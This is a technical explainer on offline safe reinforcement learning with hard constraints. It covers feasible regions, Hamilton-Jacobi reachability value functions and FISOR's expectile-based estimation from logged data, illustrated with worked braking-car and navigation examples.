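# Offline safe reinforcement learning with hard constraints: feasible regions, reachability and barrier functions

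## Cost budgets, zero-violation constraints and logged data

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by reward. At each step, the controller receives the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and outputs an action. The system moves to a new state and the step earns a reward, a number defined by the designer to measure how well the task is going. A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Usually the total is discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

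Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the system avoid certain states. Offline safe reinforcement learning also limits training to a fixed record of past operation, so the new controller tries no actions itself before it goes into service. Shipping in the Singapore Strait is an example of where this restriction makes sense. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, describe a crowded, narrow waterway where unsafe exploration is unacceptable, but where ships' automatic identification systems have left a large archive of positions, speeds and headings.

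The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FISOR, the starting point for much later work on hard constraints. Its CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor and two safety functions, h and c. The constraint function h(s) is at most 0 when the state is safe and above 0 when it is unsafe. The cost c(s) is typically max(h(s), 0), which is zero at every safe state and equals the size of the violation elsewhere. Other formulations assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step.

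### Learning from a fixed dataset

Each transition in an offline dataset records a state, the action taken there, the next state, the reward and the cost. The behaviour policy π_β is whatever produced those actions, such as human operators, older software or a mixture. Its data support consists of the states and actions that it produces with positive probability, and anything outside the support is out of distribution. A finite dataset contains only a sample from the support, so it may lack actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes.

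Actions missing from the data can cause most methods to overestimate value. These methods fit a function Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and making good decisions afterwards. The training target for each logged transition is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′ available in the next state s′. A neural network estimates Q for every a′, including actions that nobody ever took in s′. Some estimates are too high by chance, and the maximum tends to select them. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5. This overestimate enters the target for the preceding state and spreads to earlier states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as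 gross overestimation, followed by policies that exploit nonexistent value.

A controller that learns by interaction would eventually try an action whose value it had overestimated, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate. It can't do this when it learns only from a fixed dataset. The error can become arbitrarily large far from the data, as *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls it extrapolation error and recommends policies that visit much the same states and actions as those in the logs.

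Cost estimates have the opposite fault. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost favours untried actions whose cost is underestimated. An untried action can therefore appear both high-reward and safe.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several ways to limit how far a learned policy strays from the logged data. Some methods keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Others use deliberately low value estimates, or train several models of the system and penalise actions on which the models disagree. These methods do not determine whether the logged behaviour was itself safe, and a CMDP needs a constraint for that.

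### The budget and the hard constraint

A cost budget limits the expected total cost of an episode, meaning one run of the controller from start to finish:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t) ] ≤ l

The expectation E averages over start states, over random transitions and over any randomness in the policy, and l is the budget. Researchers call this a soft constraint, because it permits violations as long as the average stays low enough. The hard constraint, or zero-violation constraint, applies to every state on the trajectory:

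h(s_t) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose that each unsafe step costs 1, without discounting, and that a controller runs 100 episodes. Ninety-nine have no violations and one has 500 unsafe steps, so the average cost per episode is 5. The controller exactly meets a budget of 5 but breaks the hard constraint 500 times. A controller that commits five violations in every episode also meets the budget, although an engineer would regard the two faults as quite different. A budget of 5 is realistic, since Zheng and colleagues use it as the cost limit in two of their three groups of test tasks. Discounting gives late violations even less weight. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 500 steps into an episode adds less than 0.01 to the total cost.

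*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example of the same problem. The controller has two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and lets the episode continue; "right" ends it. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy chooses left with probability c/(1 + c), and damage varies widely from episode to episode. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6, so one episode in six is free of damage and about one in three exceeds five units. If damage must instead never exceed five units, with probability one, the optimal controller goes left five times and then stops, in every episode. This controller has the same average damage, so the budget allows the wide spread but does not require it.

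Setting l = 0 rules out every violation, because cost is never negative and so can average zero only if it is always zero, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In practice, a neural network's estimate of future cost is rarely exactly 0, and Zheng and colleagues found that the requirement leaves a highly restricted set of policies. Even with a perfect estimate, there are some states from which every policy leads to a violation.

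### Safe now and able to stay safe

Suppose a car is approaching a wall and cannot steer. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed in metres per second, and set h = −d, so that a state is unsafe only if the car has passed the wall's position. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) applies this formula to the same kind of task. If the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop.

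At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall at that speed, the constraint function is −8 and no violation has occurred, but even under full braking the car hits the wall after about 1.1 seconds, at roughly 4.5 m/s. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from it, so this state is safe but infeasible. The feasible region is the set of all feasible states, which Brahmanage and Kumar call the persistent safety set. For this car it contains the states with d ≥ v²/10, so at 8 metres the highest feasible speed is about 8.9 m/s.

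The boundary depends on the brakes as well as on h. Yang and colleagues study an emergency-braking task with a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², and with those brakes the car at 8 metres and 10 m/s would stop with 3 metres to spare. Locating the boundary therefore requires knowing the system's dynamics or having data from which to infer them. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* the braking strength is unknown at first, and each safe stop provides another measurement of it. An offline learner can use only the stops already in the log.

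Planning ahead helps only if the plan reaches far enough. Yang and colleagues show a controller that plans five steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again, a technique called model predictive control. The controller tries to use as little braking effort as possible. Without a condition on where each plan must end, it brakes too little at first, and by the time a crash falls within the five steps, full braking can no longer prevent it. A long enough horizon removed the problem. Methods based on the feasible value function cover the entire future, which they summarize in one number per state.

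A particular policy can still fail from a feasible state. For example, a careless driver can crash from 50 metres away. In the same braking task, Yang and colleagues found that the region in which a learned policy stays safe grows during training. They also show theoretically that this region can never extend beyond the feasible region.

### When transitions are random

The car above is deterministic: the same action in the same state always has the same result. With random transitions the hard constraint needs a probability, and the strict reading sets it to one:

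P( h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t ) = 1

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes safety with probability one at every step among seven common formulations. Castellano and colleagues work out what this constraint implies by computing the smallest damage budget that each action requires. Their recursion takes the worst case over every next state that has positive probability, however small. With a budget of zero, an action is admissible only if it cannot cause damage and every state it can lead to has an admissible action.

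For a noisy system, this can leave few or no feasible states. Suppose the car's brakes fail at each step with a probability of one in a million, independently of the other steps. The chance that they fail at every step until the car reaches the wall is tiny but positive, so every state in which the car moves towards the wall is infeasible, and only a stationary car remains in the feasible region. If gusts can also push a stationary car towards the wall, the region is empty.

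Logged data makes zero-violation constraints harder to use. Determining which actions are admissible requires knowing which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues prove that if every possible transition has probability at least μ, then (1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/δ) samples of each state-action pair suffice to find all possible transitions with probability 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, this is about 152,000 samples per pair. The result also assumes that any pair can be sampled on request, which is impossible with a fixed log.

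A common relaxation is the chance constraint, which requires the trajectory to remain in the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable choice of cost can make a budget imply this constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. The implication holds because the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also use. A budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore ensures that at least 99% of episodes have no unsafe steps. A budget of 5 gives no such guarantee, because it only bounds the probability by a number greater than 1. Of the two controllers with an average cost of 5, for example, one violates the constraint in 1% of its episodes and the other in all of them.

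Yang and colleagues confine their theory to deterministic systems, where "no violation" needs no such qualification.

### The Lagrangian approach and the three-way conflict

For budgets the standard technique is the Lagrangian approach, which converts the constraint into a price. Write V_r for the expected discounted reward of a policy π and V_c for its expected discounted cost. The problem becomes:

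min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[ V_r(s) − λ(V_c(s) − l) ]

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. Training improves the policy at the current λ, raises λ if the cost exceeds l or lowers it (never below 0) if the cost is under l, and repeats. The method is popular largely because standard algorithms apply at any fixed λ. Wachi and colleagues explain that if reward and cost share a discount factor, a weighted sum of the two behaves like an ordinary reward.

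A Lagrange multiplier suits a zero-violation requirement poorly. At any finite λ, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty for a violation. At an infeasible state the cost stays above zero whatever the policy, so with l = 0 the multiplier keeps rising. If all states share one multiplier, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward in feasible states too. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that three budget-type methods, including PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the widely used PPO algorithm, broke the physical stopping condition in an emergency-braking task from at least one start state, which is enough to violate a hard constraint. A fourth, CPO, respected the condition.

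Offline training also requires the policy to stay close to the data, usually through the constraint D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, where D measures how much the learned policy π differs from the behaviour policy π_β. Zheng and colleagues see a conflict among reward, safety and closeness to the data. Suppose the logs record drivers who travel at 10 m/s towards the wall and begin full braking between 9 and 15 metres from it. A reward for short trips favours late braking, while imitation favours the most common braking point. Safety rules out starting to brake less than 10 metres from the wall, although such starts are well within the data support. If all the drivers had begun at 9 metres, the logs would contain no example of braking in time, and no policy could both avoid the crash and stay within the support.

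A Lagrangian method trains the reward estimate, the cost estimate, the policy and the multiplier together, each on the current output of the others, so small errors can pass between them and grow. Zheng and colleagues varied the cost limit in three environments and found that tightening it raised the final cost of some budget-based methods.

FISOR avoids the multiplier by estimating the feasible region from the logs before it trains a policy. It then trains the policy to maximize reward inside the region and minimize violation outside it. The region depends on the dynamics and h but not on the reward, so an error in the reward estimate cannot move the safety boundary. Brahmanage and Kumar separate safety from reward in the same way for budgets above zero. Closeness to the data is harder to separate out because the region is estimated from the same logged actions as everything else.

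## The value function that marks which states can stay safe

For the braking car, the inequality d ≥ v²/10 settles whether a state is feasible. Few systems have such a formula. FISOR relies instead on the feasible value function, a number for each state whose sign gives the answer:

V_h*(s) = min over π, max over t ≥ 0, of h(s_t), starting from s_0 = s

The maximum is the largest value of h along the trajectory that a policy π produces, and the minimum is the smallest such value that any policy can achieve. If V_h*(s) ≤ 0, some policy starting from s never makes h positive, so s is feasible. If V_h*(s) > 0, every policy eventually reaches an unsafe state, so s is infeasible.

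The car's safest policy is to brake fully, and its worst moment comes when it stops. If we treat the wall as a line that the car can cross, then V_h* = v²/10 − d. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, the value is −2, because the car can stop 2 metres short. At 8 metres and the same speed, it is +2, because the car would stop 2 metres past the line.

Leaving out the minimum over policies gives V_h^π, the worst future value of h under one policy π. V_h^π can be positive even where V_h* is well below zero.

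To choose actions, a controller also needs Q_h*(s, a), the worst value of h if it takes action a now and follows the safest policy afterwards. The two functions determine each other:

Q_h*(s, a) = max{h(s), V_h*(s′)} and V_h*(s) = min over a of Q_h*(s, a)

Suppose the controller makes ten decisions a second and the car is again 12 metres away at 10 m/s. Coasting for one step covers one metre and has a Q_h* of −1, so it is still safe. Coasting for a second step has a Q_h* of 0, and a third would have a Q_h* of +1, so the controller has to brake fully at 10 metres.

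### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The function comes from Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a part of control theory that finds the states from which a system can enter, or stay out of, a target set. For safety, the target is the set of unsafe states. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) sets the problem up as a game in which a controller u tries to keep the system out of the target and a disturbance d, such as wind or a hostile pilot, tries to push it in. The disturbance may react to the controller's current action, so a state counts as safe only if the controller can keep the system out of the target against the worst-case disturbance. In the paper, safe states have positive values, the reverse of the sign convention used here.

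In continuous time, for a system with dynamics ẋ = f(x, u, d), the value satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

0 = max{ h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) }

Neither term can be positive, and at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the present moment is the worst one. If the second is zero, the worst moment lies ahead, and V stays constant along the trajectory while both players play optimally.

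The standard way to solve the equation is on a grid. The computation places nodes at regular intervals across the state space and sets V to h at each node. It then updates every node repeatedly:

V_new(x) = max{ h(x), min over u, max over d, of V_old(x + Δt f(x, u, d)) }

The point x + Δt f(x, u, d) usually falls between nodes, so the algorithm interpolates. After k sweeps, V holds the worst value of h over the next k steps, and the sweeps continue until V stops changing.

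This works well in two or three dimensions. Akametalu and colleagues used a grid of 161 × 161 nodes, about 26,000, for a system with one position and one speed. The same resolution in six dimensions, enough to describe a drone's position and velocity but not its orientation, takes about 17 trillion nodes. At four bytes per node, one copy of V would take up roughly 70 terabytes.

The grid method also needs the dynamics f, which an offline learner does not have. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that learning the value function without a model requires defining it equivalently as a recursive update. The relation between Q_h* and V_h* above has this form, and each logged transition supplies the s, a, s′ and h(s) it needs.

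The relation has more than one solution. Akametalu and colleagues point out that constants can satisfy the undiscounted update. With the signs used here, if V equals any constant C above the largest value of h, then max{h(s), C} = C at every state, and the update changes nothing. Under such a solution, every state is classed as infeasible. The grid method avoids this by starting from V = h. A neural network starts from random values and makes errors throughout training, and the update may never remove them. For example, if the network wrongly gives a value of +1 to the state of a car parked 12 metres from the wall, the next target is max{−12, 1} = 1, so the update never corrects the error.

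### A discount that makes the update converge

The remedy in FISOR is a discounted update that Zheng and colleagues take from Fisac and colleagues' *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019):

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}, with V(s′) = min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The result is a weighted average of the value the present state would have if the episode ended there and the original look-ahead value. When γ = 1, it reduces to the original relation.

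This update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate functions closer together. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most D at any state and action. Their minima over actions then differ by at most D, and taking the maximum with the same h(s) cannot increase the difference. Multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γD, and adding the same term (1 − γ)h(s) to both leaves it unchanged. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution from any starting point.

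For the parked car, repeated updates alone now lower the false value of +1. With γ = 0.99, the value after k updates is −12 + 13 × 0.99^k, which drops below zero at the eighth update and approaches −12.

The discounted solution is no longer exactly V_h*. Since h(s) is never larger than max{h(s), V(s′)}, their average can't exceed that maximum, so discounting can only lower the value. An exact solution of the discounted problem can therefore classify an infeasible state as feasible, which is the more dangerous error for a safety method, but it can't classify a feasible state as infeasible.

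How far the boundary moves depends on h. With h = −d, ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the discounted value for the car braking from 10 m/s is zero at about 9.3 metres from the wall instead of 10. A car at 9.5 metres therefore passes the test but would stop half a metre past the wall. Zheng and colleagues cite the result that the discounted solution approaches Q_h* as γ approaches 1. But a larger γ slows the contraction. Reducing an initial error to 1% takes about 460 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

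### Safety labels with only two values

Many datasets do not record how far a state is from danger. Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, a public benchmark that supplies only a cost, so they set h = −1 where the cost is zero and h = M where it is positive. They used M = 25 for every task because performance was best when the average predicted value was close to 0. A developer can check that average without running the controller.

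M also determines how far ahead the method can detect danger. Consider a state from which a violation is unavoidable and comes after k safe steps at the latest. At the violation the value is M. Each step back in time multiplies the value by γ and subtracts 1 − γ, so k steps earlier:

V = (M + 1)γ^k − 1

With M = 25 and γ = 0.99, this is 26 × 0.99^k − 1, which is positive up to k = 324 and negative after that. A state whose unavoidable violation is more than 324 steps away is therefore classified as safe. Zheng and colleagues set M to 1 in a separate group of imitation-learning tests, which lowers the limit to 68 steps. These limits are calculated from the published settings, not measured in experiments, and they assume that the network fits the discounted function perfectly.

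| Steps before an unavoidable violation | Value with M = 25 | Value with M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 14.7 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8.5 | −0.27 |
| 200 | 2.5 | −0.73 |
| 300 | 0.3 | −0.90 |
| 400 | −0.5 | −0.96 |

Whether 324 steps are enough depends on the system. The car at 10 m/s stops within two seconds, or 20 steps, so the limit never matters and, unlike the distance-based h, two-valued labels put the boundary in the right place. But a ship that cannot turn, needs ten minutes to stop and receives one command a second may be nearly 600 steps from an unavoidable collision. The discounted function would wrongly class its state as feasible for the first few minutes. Multiplying M + 1 by ten adds only about 229 steps to the limit, while raising γ to 0.999 extends it tenfold.

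With these labels, the discount also makes the value of an infeasible state lower the later the violation comes, so taking the minimum over actions selects the one that delays the violation longest. Without the discount, every infeasible state would have the value 25, and all actions in those states would look equally good.

Random transitions change what the sign of V_h means. The survey notes that the recursion then gives the expected maximum cost along a trajectory. If the safest policy has a probability p of ever violating the constraint, the undiscounted value with two-valued labels is (M + 1)p − 1. For M = 25, this is at most zero whenever p is at most 1/26 (about 3.8%), and for M = 1, whenever p is at most 50%. The condition V_h ≤ 0 is therefore a chance constraint whose level depends on M, a scale chosen for numerical convenience. The survey also describes a reachability estimation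 function, which puts the risk on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the cost value function is a fragile test

In a CMDP, let V_c*(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from s. In principle, this function already separates feasible states, where it is zero, from infeasible ones, where it is positive, so V_h* seems unnecessary.

V_c* is never negative, so the test V_c ≤ 0 has no margin for estimation error, which is also the problem with a budget of zero. V_h* can be well below zero at a feasible state, so a small error matters only near the boundary. A small positive cutoff for V_c helps, but it also accepts states that lead to distant violations. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of a single violation of cost 1 is below a cutoff of 0.1 if the violation is more than 229 steps away, and below 0.001 if it is more than 687 steps away.

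Zheng and colleagues compared the two functions on a small navigation problem in which an agent steers around two circular hazards. The training data contained 100,000 interactions, half from a trained controller and half from a random one. To find the true feasible region, they ran the safest manoeuvre, braking as hard as possible while turning away, and checked for collisions. The region with V_h ≤ 0 matched it well. The cost value, with a cutoff of 0.001, produced a much larger and inaccurate infeasible region.

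They then replaced V_h with the cost value inside FISOR and trained on eight benchmark tasks. Reward fell on all eight, and the average went from 0.39 to about −0.03, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return of any trajectory in the dataset and 1 is the highest. On CarRun, where a car drives down a corridor under a speed limit, reward dropped from 0.73 to −0.33.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution: if the method classifies most states as infeasible, it focuses on minimizing violations and ignores the reward. That explains the result on CarRun, where the cost was zero, but not on DroneRun, where reward fell from 0.30 to −0.11 while normalized cost rose from 0.55 to 5.12, more than five times the limit. Cost on CarCircle also exceeded the limit, at 2.16. An inaccurate region evidently misleads the policy about which actions are safe, as well as leaving it too little room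 to earn reward.

The ablation is strong evidence against the cost value as FISOR would use it, but it does not isolate the benefit of taking the worst moment instead of the sum. With two-valued labels, the discounted V_h plus 1 is zero at every feasible state and (M + 1)γ^k at infeasible ones, so, like the cost value, it is never negative. Testing V_h ≤ 0 is the same as applying a cutoff of 1 to this shifted function, whose values can reach 26. That cutoff is far looser than the 0.001 used in the navigation problem, and some of FISOR's advantage may come from it. A cost value with a similar tolerance would make a fairer comparison.

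### Operators that try to keep the sign exact

The discounted update gains convergence by giving up the exact boundary. An obvious alternative is to discount h itself:

V(s) = min over π, max over t ≥ 0, of γᵗ h(s_t)

Because γᵗ is positive, each term keeps the sign of h, so a violation still counts however late it comes. Akametalu and colleagues considered this formula and rejected it. Discounting should make distant moments matter less, but it moves negative terms up towards zero, which gives distant moments more weight in the maximum along a safe trajectory. For the parked car, the terms are −12, −11.88, −11.76 and so on, rising towards 0.

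Their own version shifts h before discounting. If −L is the lowest value that h can take, then h + L is never negative, and in the present signs the function is:

V(s) = −L + min over π, max over t ≥ 0, of γᵗ (h(s_t) + L)

They call this the minimum discounted reward formulation and prove that its update is a contraction. In one test they started every node at zero, which the undiscounted method does not allow, and the result was within 0.0003 of the one from their usual starting point.

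Because of the shift, the sign of the value no longer separates feasible from infeasible states. With labels of −1 and 25 and L = 1, the formula gives 26γ^k − 1, the same value as FISOR's update and with the same limit of 324 steps. Akametalu and colleagues state that no single level of their function marks the boundary, and they give two levels instead. States with values of zero or more are certainly infeasible. States with values below −L(1 − e^(−λτ)) are certainly feasible, where λ is the continuous discount rate and τ is an upper bound on the time at which the trajectory comes closest to danger. The states in between remain undecided. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 2, as in their experiment, the width of this band is 18% of L, and doubling λ increases it to 33%.

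El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the formula that Akametalu and colleagues rejected. They take the value function from earlier work on control barrier functions and derive a matching update. They state their theory for reaching a target and note that the version for avoiding one is analogous. In discrete time and the present signs, the update is:

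Q(s, a) = max{h(s), γV(s′)}

It contracts by a factor of γ for the same reason as before, and its only solution is the discounted value function. A state is infeasible exactly when this value is strictly positive. El-Hajj and colleagues also mention parallel work that builds the value from a running cost and, they say, also combines contraction with the exact meaning of reachability.

The word "strictly" matters because, over an infinite horizon, the discounted h of every safe trajectory rises to zero, so the definition gives every feasible state a value of exactly 0. The function then has no negative values, which is also the weakness of the cost value. Over a finite horizon of T steps, feasible states have values only slightly below zero. With h = −1, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, the value is −0.007. Infeasible states far from their violation are also hard to distinguish from feasible ones. With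 M = 25, an infeasible state 700 steps from its violation has a value of 0.02.

Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that as values decay towards zero, small fitting errors can flip their sign, and that this problem grows with the horizon. Their method avoids the problem by training on yes-or-no labels instead of a decaying value. The objection seems right. The exact operator has no horizon limit, but a network that approximates it does, and that limit depends on the network's accuracy.

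*Contract2Reach* (2026) gets its contraction from the time steps and uses no discount factor. Its update, again in the present signs, is:

V(s) = max{ h(s), α V_later(s) + β min over a of V(s′) }, with α + β = 1

V_later is the value at the next point in time, and it stays fixed during the update. Only the second part of the average changes between iterations, so each iteration multiplies the error by β. If the two time steps that determine α and β are equal, the error halves each time. The weights add up to 1, so the average does not pull values towards zero. The guarantee that errors shrink assumes that the update is computed exactly, using the system's dynamics to find s′ for every action.

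Wang and Zhang compared several of these approaches on a Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the reference was a grid computation with 91 × 91 × 40 nodes. The method of El-Hajj and colleagues wrongly accepted 0.21% of the infeasible states and wrongly rejected 0.91% of the feasible ones, so decay towards zero caused few errors. However, the task hardly tests the objection, because an unavoidable collision in a head-on approach is at most about ten steps away. The car covers 0.1 units per step and can turn in a circle of radius 1, while the obstacle's radius is 0.8. The method also had access to the true dynamics, and its training took about 50 minutes, compared with less than a minute and a half for FISOR.

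FISOR, which had only logged transitions, accepted no infeasible states and rejected 5.52% of the feasible ones. Wang and Zhang connect these rejections with FISOR's zero threshold, which does not exactly match the feasible boundary. The error must arise when FISOR fits its networks to the data and estimates the minimum over actions from those in the log. Discounting cannot be the cause, because it only lowers values and so makes more states look feasible.

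## Estimating the feasible region from a fixed dataset

The update for Q_h needs the smallest value of Q_h(s′, a′) over every action available in the next state, including actions missing from the dataset. As with cost estimates, the minimum is biased towards untried actions whose risk the network underestimates. Zheng and colleagues warn that searching over all actions can cause severe underestimation.

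The update does little to correct this error. The term max{h(s), V(s′)} keeps the target from falling below h(s), but h(s) is itself negative at most states that are currently safe. For example, when the braking car is 8 metres away and moving at 10 m/s, every action ends in a crash. If the network assigns a value of −1 to a braking force that no driver in the log used there, the state is wrongly classified as feasible, and so are earlier states that lead to it.

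The minimum should therefore range only over actions within the data support. Enforcing this directly requires a model of the behaviour policy, which introduces its own errors. FISOR avoids the need for this model by adapting a method that evaluates only actions in the dataset.

### Reversed expectile regression

Ordinary least squares penalises errors in both directions equally, and the number that fits a set of samples best is their mean. Expectile regression gives the two directions different weights. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, used it to estimate reward. They put more weight on logged actions whose value exceeds the current estimate for the state, which pushes the estimate up towards the best logged action. For V_h the best action has the lowest value, so FISOR reverses the weights:

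L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| u², with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

The indicator 1(u > 0) equals 1 if the logged action is riskier than the current estimate and 0 otherwise. With FISOR's setting of τ = 0.9, a safer action gets a weight of 0.9 and a riskier one gets 0.1, so a safer action moves the estimate nine times as much as a riskier one at the same distance from it.

Suppose five equally common actions at one state have Q_h values of −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their mean is 1 and their minimum is −2. The expectile for τ = 0.9 is about −0.85, so the state counts as feasible. With τ = 0.7 it is 0.30 and the state counts as infeasible, although one action is safe by a wide margin. With τ = 0.99 it is −1.85, close to the minimum.

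Kostrikov and colleagues prove the general version for reward, which is that the expectile approaches the best value among actions in the data support as τ approaches 1. They note that a larger τ makes the optimisation harder, so they tune it, using 0.9 for maze tasks and 0.7 for locomotion.

FISOR repeats three steps on batches of 256 logged transitions:

1. Adjust V_h(s) to reduce the expectile loss against Q_h(s, a) at the logged actions.
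2. Compute the target (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)} for each transition, with γ = 0.99.
3. Fit Q_h(s, a) to the target by ordinary least squares.

V_h(s′) replaces the minimum over next actions, so none of the steps needs the value of an action that isn't in the dataset. Because the steps don't involve a policy either, FISOR can estimate the feasible region before it trains a controller.

As a second precaution, Zheng and colleagues train two Q_h networks and use the larger output, while for reward they use the smaller of two outputs. If the two Q_h networks had independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the larger output would average about 0.56 above the true value. Taking the larger output therefore makes actions look riskier, which offsets some of the remaining underestimation.

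Setting τ = 0.5 would make the first step a plain average, which measures the risk of the behaviour policy. That policy can be much riskier than the safest behaviour in the log. Kostrikov and colleagues compared the two approaches for reward in a small maze, using a dataset of one good trajectory and 99 random ones. The values from evaluating the behaviour policy faded quickly with distance from the goal, while repeated expectile updates with τ = 0.95 came close to the optimal values. Repeated updates can join the start of one trajectory to the end of another. For safety, this means a state can count as feasible even if every recorded trajectory through it later broke the constraint, as long as another trajectory continues safely from some point along the route.

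Later methods keep much of this scheme. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still defines the feasible region by V_h* and Q_h*. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fit the same pair of losses to recordings of a real vehicle in extreme driving. Their h combines the distance to an obstacle with a limit on skidding. They also weight each sample by 1/(|V_h| + ε), where ε is a small constant, to concentrate training on states near the boundary.

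For any τ below 1, the exact expectile lies at or above the minimum over logged actions, so it can only shrink the region. In Zheng and colleagues' navigation task with two hazards, smaller values of τ gave smaller feasible regions. The shrinkage reduces reward, but they consider it acceptable because a smaller region is unlikely to include infeasible states.

### How many logged actions must be safe

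The navigation task uses a distance for h, whereas the benchmark tasks use only two values, −1 for a safe state and M for an unsafe one. With two values, the shrinkage can be severe. The figures below are calculated from the loss function and FISOR's published settings; Zheng and colleagues do not report them.

Suppose that a share p of the logged actions at a safe state leads to lasting safety and the rest lead to a violation at the next step. The safe actions have a Q_h of −1. With M = 25 and γ = 0.99, the others have a Q_h of −0.01 + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74. The expectile is zero when the two pulls balance:

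0.9 × p × 1 = 0.1 × (1 − p) × 24.74

The solution is p = 0.733. With FISOR's exact expectile, the state is therefore classified as feasible only if about 73% of the logged actions there are safe, although by definition one safe action is enough. With M = 1, the setting in the imitation-learning tests, the threshold is about 10%.

| τ | Safe share needed, M = 25 | Safe share needed, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
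| 0.5 | 96% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.1% |

A false alarm also spreads to earlier states. If half the actions in a state are safe, the expectile with M = 25 and τ = 0.9 is about 1.57. If every route from an earlier state passes through this one, the earlier state inherits the positive value, reduced only by the discount. More than 90 steps of a safe approach can then look infeasible.

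A large M lets the method detect distant violations, as the previous section showed, but it also raises the share of actions that must be safe for a state to count as feasible. Lowering M to 1 relaxes this requirement but cuts the horizon from 324 steps to 68. In theory, raising τ relaxes it without shortening the horizon, but the estimate then depends on the few lowest Q_h values, including any that are low by mistake.

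In continuous state spaces, the log rarely contains the same state twice. The network pools nearby states, so p is the share of safe actions across the pooled states. In logs from careful operators, p easily reaches 73%. The rule is more likely to reject feasible states near the boundary, where few actions are safe and random or careless behaviour seldom picks one.

### Averaging over random transitions

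Kostrikov and colleagues trained V and Q separately because a single network that took an expectile of the targets directly would overvalue an action that usually fails but once happened to reach a good state. Their Q regression uses ordinary least squares, so it averages over the possible next states, and the expectile then compares only the actions. FISOR has the same structure, so one lucky transition to a safe state does not by itself make a dangerous action look safe.

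An average is still not a worst case, so the test V_h ≤ 0 tolerates some risk, as the previous section showed. If an action leads to a violation at the next step with probability q and to lasting safety otherwise, the discounted regression with M = 25 gives:

Q_h = −0.01 + 0.99 × [25q − (1 − q)] = −1 + 25.74q

This is at most zero for q up to about 3.9%, so FISOR passes any action with a smaller one-step risk.

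A state with repeated risk is less likely to count as feasible, because the value of the next state already includes later risks. If every action in every safe state carries the same risk q, the value stays below zero only if q is under about 0.04%. At that limit, the chance of a violation over 1,000 steps is still 33%. These figures, too, are calculated from the published settings. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that constraints involving disturbances or probabilities can be difficult for FISOR.

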